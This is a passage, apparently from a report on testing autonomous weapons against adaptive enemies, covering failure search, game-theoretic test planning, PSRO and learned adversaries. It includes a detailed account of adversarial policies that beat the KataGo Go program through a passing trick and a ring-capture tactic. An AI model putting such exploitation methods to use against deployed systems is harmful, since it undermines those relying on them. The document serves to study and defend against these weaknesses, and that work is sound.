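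Now suppose the attacker hides a lookout near the base and keeps an armed drone one minute's flight away. When the interceptor lands, the drone sets off and arrives with two minutes to spare. The defence fails every time, although the attacker's only new resource is the lookout.

Adaptive stress testing would find this failure, because it can search over combinations of landing and attack. But if its probability model treated the two as independent, it would give the failure a probability of about 5%, as if they had coincided by chance.

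Testers who think of the lookout can include it in an ordinary search by replacing the arrival time with a rule, "attack so many seconds after the interceptor lands", and using the optimiser to find the number of seconds. The search would then cover a small family of policies, but only because the testers had thought of that family. This is one reason to train an opponent policy by machine learning instead.

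### Failures that no enemy could cause

The search can also produce failures that an enemy is unlikely to cause. In some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot received an instruction from ACAS X and did the opposite until the response delay ended. This was possible because the search controlled the pilots of both aircraft. An enemy in one aircraft has no control over the pilot of the other, and few defenders would fly towards the danger just after a warning. Developers may still want to protect pilots from such mistakes, but these cases don't belong in an estimate of how a system performs against an enemy.

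The same experiment also produced failures with the opposite problem. In some encounters, two aircraft flew level at different altitudes until one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed. Lee and colleagues call this extremely unlikely, since pilots do not normally fly so aggressively, and point out that earlier warnings would help but would also cause more alerts. Weighing the rarity of the manoeuvre against the extra alerts is sensible for civil aviation, but a hostile pilot might make exactly this manoeuvre on purpose. The probability model came from radar records of ordinary American air traffic, which provide very little evidence of what such a pilot would do.

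Ranking a weapon's failures by their probability in ordinary operation can put the most dangerous ones at the bottom of the list. Testers could instead rank them by the equipment and information the enemy would need to cause them and the losses it would have to accept. The attack during the battery change would rank near the top because it needs only a lookout and one drone.

### The guidebook's example of adversarial testing

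The Department of Defense guidebook's entry on adversarial testing recommends realistic simulated adversaries and attacks that change as testers learn more about the system. Its only technical reference, the 2018 paper by Tuncali and colleagues about the self-driving car, has no such adversary. The pedestrian in the paper's simulation turns back on reaching the far lane, whatever the car does. The paper's title uses "adversarial" much as machine learning researchers do, for inputs chosen because they make a model go wrong.

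The goals also differ. Tuncali and colleagues wanted to find collisions that the car could have avoided, and considered it important to separate them from those that a pedestrian or another driver had made unavoidable. This is fair because a car cannot be expected to avoid every collision. An enemy, however, would try to create situations that the weapon cannot escape, and would have little interest in near misses, which were the main target of the search.

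Parts of the method carry over to weapons. An enemy can repaint its vehicles, and a search over colours, vehicle models and fog could reveal the combinations in which a weapon's camera fails to recognise a vehicle. Because the simulation includes everything from the camera to the brakes, it also shows which recognition errors lead to a bad action and which are harmless. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), an extended version of the work, searches over a broad class of behaviours by other road users. It can also test timing requirements, such as whether the car correctly classifies an object within a second of its becoming visible to the laser sensor. Both would be useful for testing a weapon that has to recognise a target quickly. However, the goal of the search still comes from the car's requirements, not from what the other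 road users want.

The paper is therefore useful for finding weaknesses in perception that an enemy might exploit, but poorly suited to testing against adaptive adversaries. The guidebook warns that assumptions about an adversary's behaviour may not fully represent real threats, but a programme that closely followed the paper it cites would hardly model that behaviour.

### When a search is enough

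Failure search suits conditions that nobody chooses, such as wind, tides and most hardware faults. It can also be enough for an enemy who has to commit in advance. If soldiers put out decoys overnight and leave, the number and position of the decoys are a fixed x by the time the weapon arrives the next morning. The same applies when the enemy has no time to react, as in the last moments of a missile's flight. The enemy can still learn between engagements, so testers would need to repeat the search when a new type of decoy appears that X does not cover.

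A search that controls both the opponent's moves and chance events can sometimes give a stronger assurance. An opponent's moves in any one engagement form a sequence, whatever policy it follows, so a search that tried every possible sequence of moves and chance events would include it. If such a search found no failure, no opponent limited to the same moves could cause one in that simulation. A search that tries only fixed plans and averages over chance does not give this assurance, as the example of the battery change shows.

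Trying every possible condition is difficult, and Lee and colleagues note that falsification generally cannot prove the absence of failures. Formal verification can prove it for a mathematical model of the system, either by checking the model exhaustively or by proving a property of it, but it is hard to apply to large and complex systems. The results of both methods depend on how accurate the simulation or model is.

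The weapon must also keep the same policy throughout the search, because if it keeps learning, a failure found early may no longer exist by the end. Mullins experimented with a vehicle that kept learning while RAPT tested it, and found that the choice of tests strongly affected what it learned. Some ways of choosing tests made the vehicle more robust, while others prevented its learning from converging.

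More recent work feeds the results of a search back into training. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes a ship's motion planner trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the developers run a search for scenarios in which the planner violates a formal requirement, and add these to the scenarios it trains on. The paper compares this with earlier work by Pinto and colleagues, who alternated between training a controller and training an adversary, and rewarded the adversary for the controller's failures.

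A weapons test could also combine the two approaches by having the optimiser choose the weather, terrain and starting positions, while an opponent with its own policy chooses its moves within each engagement. The conditions that produced low scores would be those that favour this opponent, such as fog that hides its drones from the interceptor but leaves the runway visible to its lookout. The optimiser should not also control the opponent's luck, or the test would again produce coincidences that no enemy could arrange.

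## Planning a test as a game against the enemy

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, lets testers treat the enemy's tactic as a choice the enemy makes instead of a fixed test condition. Testers list the policies the weapon can use and the tactics open to the enemy, choose how to score the results, and state what each side knows when it acts. They then measure or simulate the score for each policy against each tactic. From the resulting table they can calculate how best to use the weapon against an enemy who learns, what result this guarantees, and which pairings most need more test runs.

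The example of the interceptor drone with two behaviours is small enough to solve by hand. Behaviour 1 stops 90% of attacks with decoys but only 30% of low approaches, while behaviour 2 stops 40% of attacks with decoys and 60% of low approaches. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss, if the base cares only about the share of attacks it stops and the attackers care only about the share that get through.

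### Mixing two behaviours

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a side's policies, and the side then picks one at random. If the interceptor uses behaviour 1 with probability p, its success rate in per cent is

40 + 50p against decoys, and

60 − 30p against a low approach.

Attackers who have worked out p will choose whichever tactic gives the lower rate, so the interceptor does best where the two rates are equal, at p = 1/4. Using behaviour 1 a quarter of the time guarantees a rate of 52.5% whatever the attackers do, compared with 30% for behaviour 1 alone and 40% for behaviour 2 alone.

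The minimax value of a game is the best result a side can guarantee itself, here 52.5%. In a larger table, where a_ij is the score of policy i against tactic j and x_i is the probability of using policy i, the value is

v = max over x of [ min over j of (x_1 a_1j + x_2 a_2j + …) ].

The attackers can do the matching calculation. If they use decoys in 37.5% of their attacks, each of the interceptor's behaviours stops 52.5%, so the interceptor cannot do better than that. By the minimax theorem, the two calculations agree in any zero-sum game with a finite table. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

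Exploitability is how far a system's result falls below the minimax value when the attacker plays a best response. Behaviour 1 has an exploitability of 22.5 points and behaviour 2 has 12.5. An interceptor that splits its flights evenly between the two has an exploitability of 7.5 points, because attackers who always fly low hold it to 45%. The one-quarter mixture has an exploitability of zero.

The guarantee holds on average over many attacks, and only if the interceptor chooses its behaviour at random. If it used behaviour 1 on every fourth flight, attackers could learn the pattern and choose when to send decoys or fly low to exploit it.

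### What each side sees before it acts

Mixing works only while the attackers cannot tell which behaviour they face. If behaviour 1 made the drone circle higher, for example, a lookout could recognise it and tell the attackers before they chose how to attack. They would then fly low against behaviour 1 and use decoys against behaviour 2. The one-quarter mixture would stop only 37.5% of attacks (a quarter of 30% plus three quarters of 40%), while behaviour 2 alone would stop 40%.

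| What the sides know | Best plan for the interceptor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers see the behaviour in use before choosing a tactic | Behaviour 2 every time | 40% |
| Neither side sees the other's choice | Behaviour 1 a quarter of the time | 52.5% |
| The interceptor recognises the attack before choosing a behaviour | Behaviour 1 against decoys, behaviour 2 against a low approach | 60% |

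The same drone, with the same four measured success rates, can therefore score 40%, 52.5% or 60%. If the test plan doesn't specify what the red team can see, it is unclear which score applies.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the lookout recognises the behaviour in only some attacks, the one-quarter mixture remains the best plan until that share passes five in six. Above that, using behaviour 2 alone is best. A designer could use this result to decide whether to make the two behaviours look alike from the ground.

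In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game (after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg), one side commits itself and the other responds. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how to solve the version in which a defender moves first. The analyst works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the defender best off after that response. In the interceptor's case, the attacker's best responses leave 30% under behaviour 1 and 40% under behaviour 2, so the analyst picks behaviour 2.

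The outcome of such a game depends heavily on what the follower observes. Attackers who know that the interceptor uses behaviour 1 a quarter of the time, but don't know which behaviour it is using today, still cannot push it below 52.5%. A base could publish the probabilities without losing anything, as long as it kept each day's draw secret.

### Putting probabilities on the enemy's choice

The leader-follower solution requires the defender to know what the attacker wants, and a defender who uses minimax prepares for the worst tactic even if the enemy is unlikely to use it. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst instead takes one side's point of view and estimates the probabilities of the other side's choices by modelling how the enemy decides. The model includes uncertainty about the enemy's aims, resources and way of reasoning.

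The calculation usually relies on simulation. The analyst draws one possible attacker, with particular values and beliefs, works out which tactic that attacker would choose, and repeats this many times. The forecast probability of each tactic is the share of draws in which the attacker chooses it. The analyst then picks the defence with the highest expected score.

Suppose the attackers can see that the base uses behaviour 2. Switching from a low approach to decoys would raise their success rate from 40% to 60%, but decoys cost money. An attacker will use them only if the extra 20 percentage points are worth more to it than the money. If the analyst thinks the cost is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 40 points to the attacker, there is an even chance that the attacker will use decoys. The analyst would then forecast that behaviour 2 stops 50% of attacks, instead of the 40% forecast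 by a game in which attackers care only about getting through.

The analyst can also be unsure how the enemy reasons. Banks and colleagues give the example of an opponent who is equally likely to seek an equilibrium, to act without considering the other side, or to assume the other side is unreflective and respond to that. In the interceptor example, an equilibrium-seeking attacker uses decoys in 37.5% of attacks. An unreflective attacker might keep using them in 70%, out of habit. The third type expects the base to stay with behaviour 1 and never uses them. If all three are equally likely, the forecast is that about 36% of attacks will use decoys, and behaviour 2 is slightly better (52.8% against 51.5%). But if the chance of an unreflective attacker rises from a third to a half, and the other two remain equally likely, behaviour 1 is better (56.6% against 51.1%).

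This sensitivity is the method's main weakness for weapons testing. A modest change in opinion about the enemy reversed the choice of behaviour, and there is little evidence before fielding to show which opinion is right. The method also tends to recommend a single behaviour, which the enemy can learn to defeat. Its advantage is that analysts must state their assumptions about the enemy as numbers, which others can challenge and correct using later observations.

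Banks and colleagues list applications of adversarial risk analysis to convoy routes, piracy and protection from drones. But according to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), most of the literature analyses small examples with few choices. A tester could reasonably report the minimax value as a guarantee and the forecast as an expectation, as long as the tester also states the beliefs the forecast is based on.

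### Building the table one response at a time

The interceptor's table has four cells, each pairing a behaviour with a tactic, but a realistic table can be too large to write down. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) describes a game in which the defence decides which parts of a map each of its players can see. The number of possible defences can approach 2^(defenders × locations). With three defenders and 20 locations, that limit is 2^60, or about a billion billion.

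The paper handles this with the double oracle algorithm, which begins with a few policies for each side and adds others only when they would help. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Solve the game for the policies now in the table.
2. For each side, search all its possible policies for a best response to the other side's current mixture.
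3. Add any best response that improves on the current solution, or stop if there is none.

Starting the interceptor's game with only behaviour 1 and decoys gives this sequence:

| Round | Policies in the table | Solution | Best responses to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour 1; decoys | 90% | Low approach |
| 2 | Behaviour 1; decoys, low approach | 30%, as the attackers always fly low | Behaviour 2 |
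| 3 | Behaviours 1 and 2; decoys, low approach | 52.5%, with behaviour 1 a quarter of the time | None |

The best responses also limit how far the current answer can be from the true value. In round 1, behaviour 1 stops only 30% of attacks when attackers respond to it, and no behaviour stops more than 90% of attacks with decoys, so the true value is between 30% and 90%. In round 2, the upper limit drops to 60%, the most that any behaviour achieves against a low approach. In round 3, the two limits meet at 52.5%.

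In such a small game, the algorithm eventually fills in the whole table. It is more useful when some tactics are poor. Suppose the attackers could also come in high and fast, and the interceptor stopped 80% of those attacks with behaviour 1 and 70% with behaviour 2. The high approach would never be a best response, so the testers would need to know only enough about it to rule it out.

Researchers in robot planning developed the algorithm in 2003 for plans whose costs an adversary controls. It always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game, but in the worst case it has to add every policy first, according to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

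### Learned responses and what they cost

A drone's policy covers thousands of situations, so there are too many possible policies to list and check for the best response. The policy space response oracles (PSRO) method, introduced in 2017, keeps the double oracle's cycle but usually finds responses by reinforcement learning. It also estimates the scores in the table by simulation, and can train new policies against mixtures other than the equilibrium of the current table. According to the survey, algorithms inspired by PSRO beat human experts at the strategy game StarCraft.

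Learning gives only an approximate best response, which weakens the stopping rule. If training finds no attack that beats the interceptor, there may be none, or the training may have been too short. The measured exploitability is therefore a lower bound on the true exploitability.

Another difficulty is the amount of computation needed, since each cycle trains a new policy for each side. Three papers from 2026 describe different ways to reduce this. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) lets both sides learn from one shared set of simulated games. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, standard PSRO used 10,000 training games per player in each of 100 cycles, or 2 million in total. The best shared version was nearly as accurate with half as many.

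Sharing the data alone did not work, because games between the current policies contain few of the situations that a new policy would create. The researchers solved this by having players collect some of the data with their half-trained new policies. Testers who train a simulated enemy on recordings of past exercises would face the same problem, because the recordings would show little of what a new tactic leads to.

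*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses which policy to add more carefully than standard PSRO does. It trains several candidates, estimates how exploitable the whole set of policies would be with each one added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the response found while evaluating it. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, estimated exploitability after 153.6 million simulated steps was 0.046 with the new method and 0.193 with standard PSRO, where 0 is perfect. The new method had already reached 0.160 after a quarter of those steps. The best of the other methods finished at 0.132, so part of the lead over standard PSRO reflects a weak baseline. In the smallest game tested, standard PSRO was slightly better.

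*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) changes how the mixture is weighted when a new policy is added. An earlier method reset all the policies to equal weights, which discarded what it had learned. The new method gives the added policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start, calculated from the opponent's average play. With a suitable setting for how much this history counts, the new method substantially lowered exploitability for the same number of learning rounds.

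These gains are real but come from matrix games, card games and simple simulated chases, and even the more efficient methods need far more engagements than any test range could stage. PSRO can build the list of policies and tactics in simulation. Testers then have to choose a few of the pairings to check on the range.

### Spending test runs on an uncertain table

The success rates in the interceptor's table were exact, but real tests only estimate them. With 20 runs per cell, a 30% success rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 20). The true rate could easily be 15% or 45%, and the uncertainty is larger if one red team flies all the runs.

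The mixture is fairly robust to such errors. If the testers misestimate one cell by 10 points in either direction and calculate the mixture from the incorrect table, the interceptor's true guarantee drops by between 1 and 5 points. Errors in the cells for behaviour 2 cause the largest drops.

Some cells matter more because both sides use them more. At the equilibrium, behaviour 2 meets a low approach in 47% of attacks (0.75 × 0.625), while behaviour 1 meets decoys in only 9% (0.25 × 0.375). A one-point error in a cell shifts the estimated value by roughly that share of a point. With 80 runs in total, the most precise estimate of the value comes from dividing them as follows:

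| | Decoys | Low approach |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour 1 | 5 runs | 12 runs |
| Behaviour 2 | 24 runs | 39 runs |

This plan gives a standard error of 5.2 points for the value, compared with 6.2 for 20 runs in every cell. An equal division would need about 114 runs in total to match it. The testers cannot know the ideal division until they estimate the table, so they need an initial round of tests.

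Allen, Hernandez and Alomair developed a method for this problem at Ohio State University, described in *Optimal Off-line Experimentation for Games* (2020). "Off-line" means before the real contest, in a simulation, in a war game or on a test range. They describe each side's options as combinations of factor levels, as in an ordinary designed experiment, and fit a statistical model that predicts the score for every pairing of the two sides' options, including untested pairings. The model includes the effect of each factor and the interactions between one side's factors and the other's. These interactions are essential because without them each side's best option would not depend on what the other side did.

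Their criterion for the initial runs is to minimise the average variance of the predictions,

(σ² / mn) × the sum over all cells of f′(X′X)⁻¹f.

Here m and n are the numbers of options for the two sides, and σ² is the variance between repeated runs. The vector f describes the settings in a cell, and the matrix X describes the settings of all the planned runs. The expression depends on the test scores only through σ², which scales the result for every plan equally, so a computer can compare plans before anyone runs a test.

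In one simulated contest, a red team attacks two computers and a blue team defends them. The red team chooses when, if ever, to use a captured firewall, and whether to persist after a failure. The blue team chooses which machine to start on, whether to inspect the firewall for signs of intrusion, and whether to keep looking for a patch after failing to find one. The red team has six options and the blue team has eight, which gives 48 combinations. The statistical model has 16 terms. The average variance fell steeply as the number of runs rose towards 24 and only slowly after that, so the researchers tested 24 combinations and repeated each simulation ten times.

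The predicted table had one equilibrium. The red team should use the firewall only to reach the machine behind it, and should persist. The blue team should start at the firewall, inspect it, and move on if no patch turns up. Allen and colleagues calculated a 95.0% chance that this was a true equilibrium rather than a product of random error, so they stopped after half the runs needed for a complete table. Their formula took about half a second. Solving thousands of randomly varied tables gave a similar 96.5% but took 8.9 hours.

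The 95.0% figure gives limited reassurance because it assumes that the statistical model has the right form. The model leaves out interactions between one side's own choices, such as whether persistence helps attackers more when they ignore the firewall. None of the 24 runs combined the red and blue options that make up the predicted equilibrium, so the equilibrium's scores come entirely from the model. A weapons tester should run such a combination before relying on the prediction.

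If the initial runs leave too much doubt, the method adds runs one at a time. After each run, it solves the table again and picks the next cell. 95% of the time, it picks a cell where at least one side's option belongs to a candidate equilibrium. In a six-by-eight table with one equilibrium that involves no mixing, these are the 13 cells in the equilibrium's row and column. The other 5% of the time, it picks from the remaining cells, because a tester who never tried them could miss an equilibrium.

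*Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) gives theoretical support for this concentration. When a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which neither player mixes strategies, a known lower limit on the number of samples needed to identify it depends only on the scores in the equilibrium's row and column. The paper presents an algorithm whose sample count comes close to that limit.

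Firm guarantees for a whole table require many more sorties. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) gives a formula for the number of samples per cell that ensures a near-equilibrium. For the interceptor's four cells, with each sortie scored pass or fail, it would take about 1,000 sorties per cell to be 95% sure that neither side could gain more than 10 points by switching. The formula covers the worst case, and most tables need fewer, but a live test with 20 sorties per cell is still far too small for that assurance.

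### The lowest of several noisy scores

The lowest of several measured success rates tends to understate the true worst case, a bias that their average does not have. Suppose a red team tries five tactics 20 times each, and the interceptor's true success rate is 50% against every one. Each measured rate has a standard error of 11 points, so some will be low by chance, and the lowest of the five will be about 37% on average. A tester who reported this as the interceptor's performance against the most effective tactic would understate it by 13 points. With ten tactics, the error would grow to about 17 points.

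More thorough red teaming can make a weapon look worse even if the extra tactics are no more effective than those already tried. A developer who tries several behaviours and reports the one with the highest measured rate tends to overestimate the weapon's performance.

The usual remedy is to use the existing runs only to choose the tactic against which the interceptor did worst, then test that tactic again and report only the new runs, which in the example would average 50%. This removes the bias in the chosen tactic's score, but the first round may have picked the wrong tactic. If the interceptor really did worse against another tactic, the new runs would make it look too good. Retesting the two or three tactics with the lowest scores reduces that risk, though picking the lowest of the new scores would bring back some of the bias.

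### Enemies who make mistakes or have other aims

Critics object that people do not reason as game theory assumes. Banks and colleagues note that people rarely think more than two steps ahead about each other's reasoning, except in highly structured games such as chess. They also call game theory's solutions pessimistic and expensive, because opponents are often less ruthless and calculating than the theory supposes.

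The minimax guarantee still holds despite this objection, because it applies against every opponent, including one who chooses badly. But a base that relies on it may miss an opportunity. If the attackers keep using decoys in 70% of their attacks, behaviour 1 would stop 72% of attacks, while the one-quarter mixture would still stop 52.5%. A base could gain the extra 19.5 percentage points for as long as the habit lasts, provided that it notices the change before the attackers have exploited behaviour 1 for long. An enemy can make that change without game theory, just by noticing which attacks get through.

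The enemy's aims are a more serious difficulty. If decoys are so expensive that the attackers never use them, behaviour 2 stops 60% of attacks, 7.5 points more than the mixture. But if the base chooses behaviour 2 on that assumption and is wrong about the cost, it stops only 40%, which is 12.5 points below the mixture. Behaviour 2 alone is better than the mixture only if the expected share of attacks with decoys is below 37.5%.

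Wars are also not zero-sum, because both sides may want to avoid some outcomes, such as shooting down an airliner. The minimax value is still a guarantee for the score the testers chose, whatever the enemy wants, but testers can no longer use it to predict what the enemy will do. The guarantee covers only what the score counts, and the score may leave out how many interceptors were used. Testers can score each side separately, as in the capture-the-flag experiment, which was not zero-sum, but such games may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them.

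The calculation cannot account for a tactic missing from the list. The attackers might learn to release decoys and then approach low behind them, which behaviour 1 stops 50% of the time and behaviour 2 stops 45%. Using behaviour 1 in one-quarter of flights and behaviour 2 in the rest would then stop 46.25% of attacks, below the 52.5% that this mixture was supposed to guarantee. Solving the game again with the new tactic included raises the result only to 47.1%, using behaviour 1 in three flights out of seven. To do much better, the developers would need to create a new behaviour. Machine learning can find some missing tactics, but only those that the simulation allows.

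Randomising also makes more work for testers and lawyers, who must examine every behaviour the weapon might pick, and for investigators, who need a record of which one it used. A commander may dislike a weapon that responds differently to identical attacks.

There appears to be no public example of a weapons programme that plans its tests this way, but test plans are often secret, so some programme may have tried it. Allen and colleagues mention combat aircraft and war games as motivation, but list efficient methods for testing military systems only as future work. A programme that already runs a designed experiment could start with little extra work, by publishing a table of the success rate for each behaviour against each tactic and solving it as a game.

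## Training an opponent by machine learning

PSRO trains new policies for both sides in every cycle. When the weapon already has its software, testers only need to train the opponent. This opponent, called a learned adversary, is a policy trained by machine learning to beat that particular weapon through repeated play against it, usually in simulation.

### The training procedure

The testers first load a copy of the weapon's software into the simulator and switch off any learning, so that the weapon keeps the same policy throughout, as in a search for failures.

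The testers then give the agent control of the enemy's equipment and reward it when the system fails. In a test of the interceptor drone, the reward could be 1 when an attacking drone reaches the base and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with more or less random actions and improves over many thousands of engagements.

The reward is easy to get wrong. By default, CyberWheel, a simulator of attacks on computer networks, rewards the attacker for damaging a decoy machine and the defender for luring the attacker there. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trident* that the attacker can then collect points from decoys without harming anything of value, while the defender's score also rises. They instead deducted points from the attacker for contact with a decoy.

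An untrained agent that faces a strong system may lose every engagement. Its reward is then always 0, so it has nothing to learn from. Testers therefore raise the difficulty in steps, which machine learning researchers call a curriculum. The agent might first face an old version of the interceptor's software, then the current version with slowed reactions, and finally the current version at full strength. It moves up a step when it wins often enough. Only results from the last step count as a test of the weapon.

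Testers end up with a reusable opponent, an estimate of how often it wins, and recordings of the engagements. Engineers need the recordings to work out what went wrong, because a neural network provides no explanation of its tactics.

### What the agent needs access to

A realistic copy of a system can be too slow for training. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) report that they could not train an agent on a realistic copy of a computer network, with 37 virtual machines, because each action took too long. They wrote a faster, simpler simulation instead. A weapons tester would likewise need the weapon's software in a form that runs in a simulator, preferably much faster than real time.

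The agent can have different levels of access to the weapon's software. With black-box access, it sees only how the weapon behaves in each engagement. With grey-box access, it can also present the software with any situation and read the response, which lets it predict what the weapon would do and plan ahead. White-box access adds the software's internal workings, including the numerical weights of its neural networks.

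An enemy is unlikely to have grey-box access to a new weapon unless it steals the software or captures a working example. Testers may still want to give the agent this access, because it makes training more efficient and enemies do capture weapons. They should decide separately what the agent can observe during an engagement. An agent can practise against the real software a million times and still observe, in each engagement, only what an enemy's radar or lookout could detect. In the Trident experiments, attack programs were penalised for trying to read hidden information, such as which machines were decoys.

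### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022). They trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that explores how the game might continue. It learned by playing against itself, which is called self-play.

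KataGo seemed hard to attack because it played far better than any human, and self-play should have exposed any weakness that was easy to exploit. Earlier attacks of this kind had mostly beaten simulated robots with below-human skill.

The researchers froze KataGo and gave the new agent grey-box access, so that when it searched ahead it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The agent started from a random network, partly so that it would look for weaknesses instead of becoming another good Go player. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It trained first against early saved versions of KataGo playing without search, then against the newest version, and then against that version with increasing amounts of search.

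The agent's first successful tactic depended on how a game of Go ends. Players surround territory with stones, and the game is over when both pass. The agent left scattered stones in territory that KataGo appeared to control. KataGo passed, the agent passed too, and under the scoring rules for computer Go the territory did not count for KataGo because those stones were still in it. The agent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

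Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The agent lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. They repeated the training and got a different attack. The new agent, which they call the cyclic adversary, lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, slowly surrounds it and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

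Training this second agent took just under 14% of KataGo's training computation. Its results against KataGo without the added rule were as follows:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search reduces the weakness but is not a practical fix, because ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 84%.

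### Beating a champion and losing to amateurs

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. This is an example of non-transitivity, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as players improve, but this result shows that at least one still exists at a very high level.

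Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for non-transitivity, in this case an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. Such an opponent must be exploiting something specific to KataGo, whereas one that won by playing better Go would have shown only that better play is possible. A weapons tester could make the same check by running the learned adversary against other defences, including simple ones. If it beats only the system under test, the developers have a particular fault to look for, but if it beats all of them, it may just have faster drones or better all-round tactics.

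Because wins are not transitive, a weapon that beats a series of increasingly skilled opponents may still lose to an unskilled one with the right tactic. Tests against weak opponents are therefore still useful after the weapon has beaten strong ones.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had practiced against KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited this weakness. Long use by skilled people is therefore weak evidence that a system has no such fault, at least when those people are trying to play well rather than to break it.

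### Transfer to other programs and to people

An attack would be a limited threat if it worked only for the agent that learned it and only against the exact copy it practised on. The cyclic adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs it had never met, though far fewer than against KataGo. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was at a disadvantage because it kept predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo.

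People transferred the attack much more successfully. A Go expert on the research team learned the tactic by studying the recorded games, without help from a computer. On a public Go server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program that other people ran. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the tactic against several leading programs.

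A match in July 2026 shows how large an advantage it is to know the weakness. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (Kang, 2026, *Ten Years after the AlphaGo Shock*). But Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026, *South Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo*). In the second game, he planned to keep the position small and protect his early lead. Shin needed two extra stones to win by playing good Go, while someone who knew the weakness could give KataGo nine extra stones and still win.

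This is worrying for weapons because the expert needed neither KataGo's software nor many games against it. An enemy could train an agent against a similar weapon that it owns, or against an imitation it has built, and teach the tactic to its crews. Testers also should not dismiss a weakness just because the learned adversary transfers badly. The agent's win rate was 3.5% and the expert's was over 90%, so someone who understands the tactic may be able to adapt it.

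The attack has continued to work despite several attempts to repair KataGo. The newest published tests appear to be in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025), which covers versions up to May 2024. A newly trained cyclic adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which used 65,536 search steps per move.

### Why the result is a lower bound

Let u(π) be the system's success rate against an opponent with policy π, and v the minimax value. Then

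exploitability = v − (the minimum of u(π) over all π) ≥ v − u(learned adversary).

The inequality holds because the worst opponent does at least as much damage as any opponent the testers have found. For example, the interceptor that splits its flights evenly between its two behaviours has an exploitability of 7.5 points. If training stops early and produces an attacker that flies low only 80% of the time, the interceptor stops 49% of that attacker's attacks. The testers then measure an exploitability of 3.5 points, less than half the true figure.

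KataGo's match results give a lower bound on its exploitability, which nobody can compute exactly. If two players alternate colours, the best possible player can guarantee winning half the games. KataGo won 28% of 50 games at ten million search steps, so its exploitability is at least about 22 percentage points, subject to sampling error.

A trained attacker's win rate can greatly understate how vulnerable a system is. Tseng and colleagues trained several attackers against a version of the Go program KataGo that had been through nine rounds of attack and repair. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version, won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps. Another, trained with 26%, won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 steps. A tester who had only the first attacker would have had little reason to suspect that KataGo could lose so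 often.

More computation is part of the explanation, but the two attackers also had different starting points and training histories. The bound may not hold on the battlefield, because it applies to the simulated weapon against an opponent with the access that the testers allowed. A win that depends on a fault in the simulator is not evidence about the real weapon.

### Populations of opponents

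A single training run tends to settle on one way to win. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack only after they had blocked the passing trick, which took much less training to learn. If they had stopped after fixing the first weakness, they would have missed the more serious one. Testers can do the same by blocking each weakness they find, even with a crude rule, and training the opponent again.

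Testers can also train several opponents with different starting points, rewards or equipment. Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from an early stage of the original agent. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules then prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attack did not involve capturing rings, and it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps. Another attacker with the same starting point, trained against a different version, again learned to capture rings. A new starting point makes a different attack more likely but does not guarantee one.

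Varied opponents also matter when training the weapon. Suppose developers improve the interceptor by self-play, with each side learning only to beat the other's latest policy. When the attackers use decoys, the interceptor's best response is behaviour 1. The attackers then switch to flying low, the interceptor switches to behaviour 2, the attackers return to decoys, and the interceptor returns to behaviour 1. Each side keeps beating the other's latest policy, but neither makes lasting progress.

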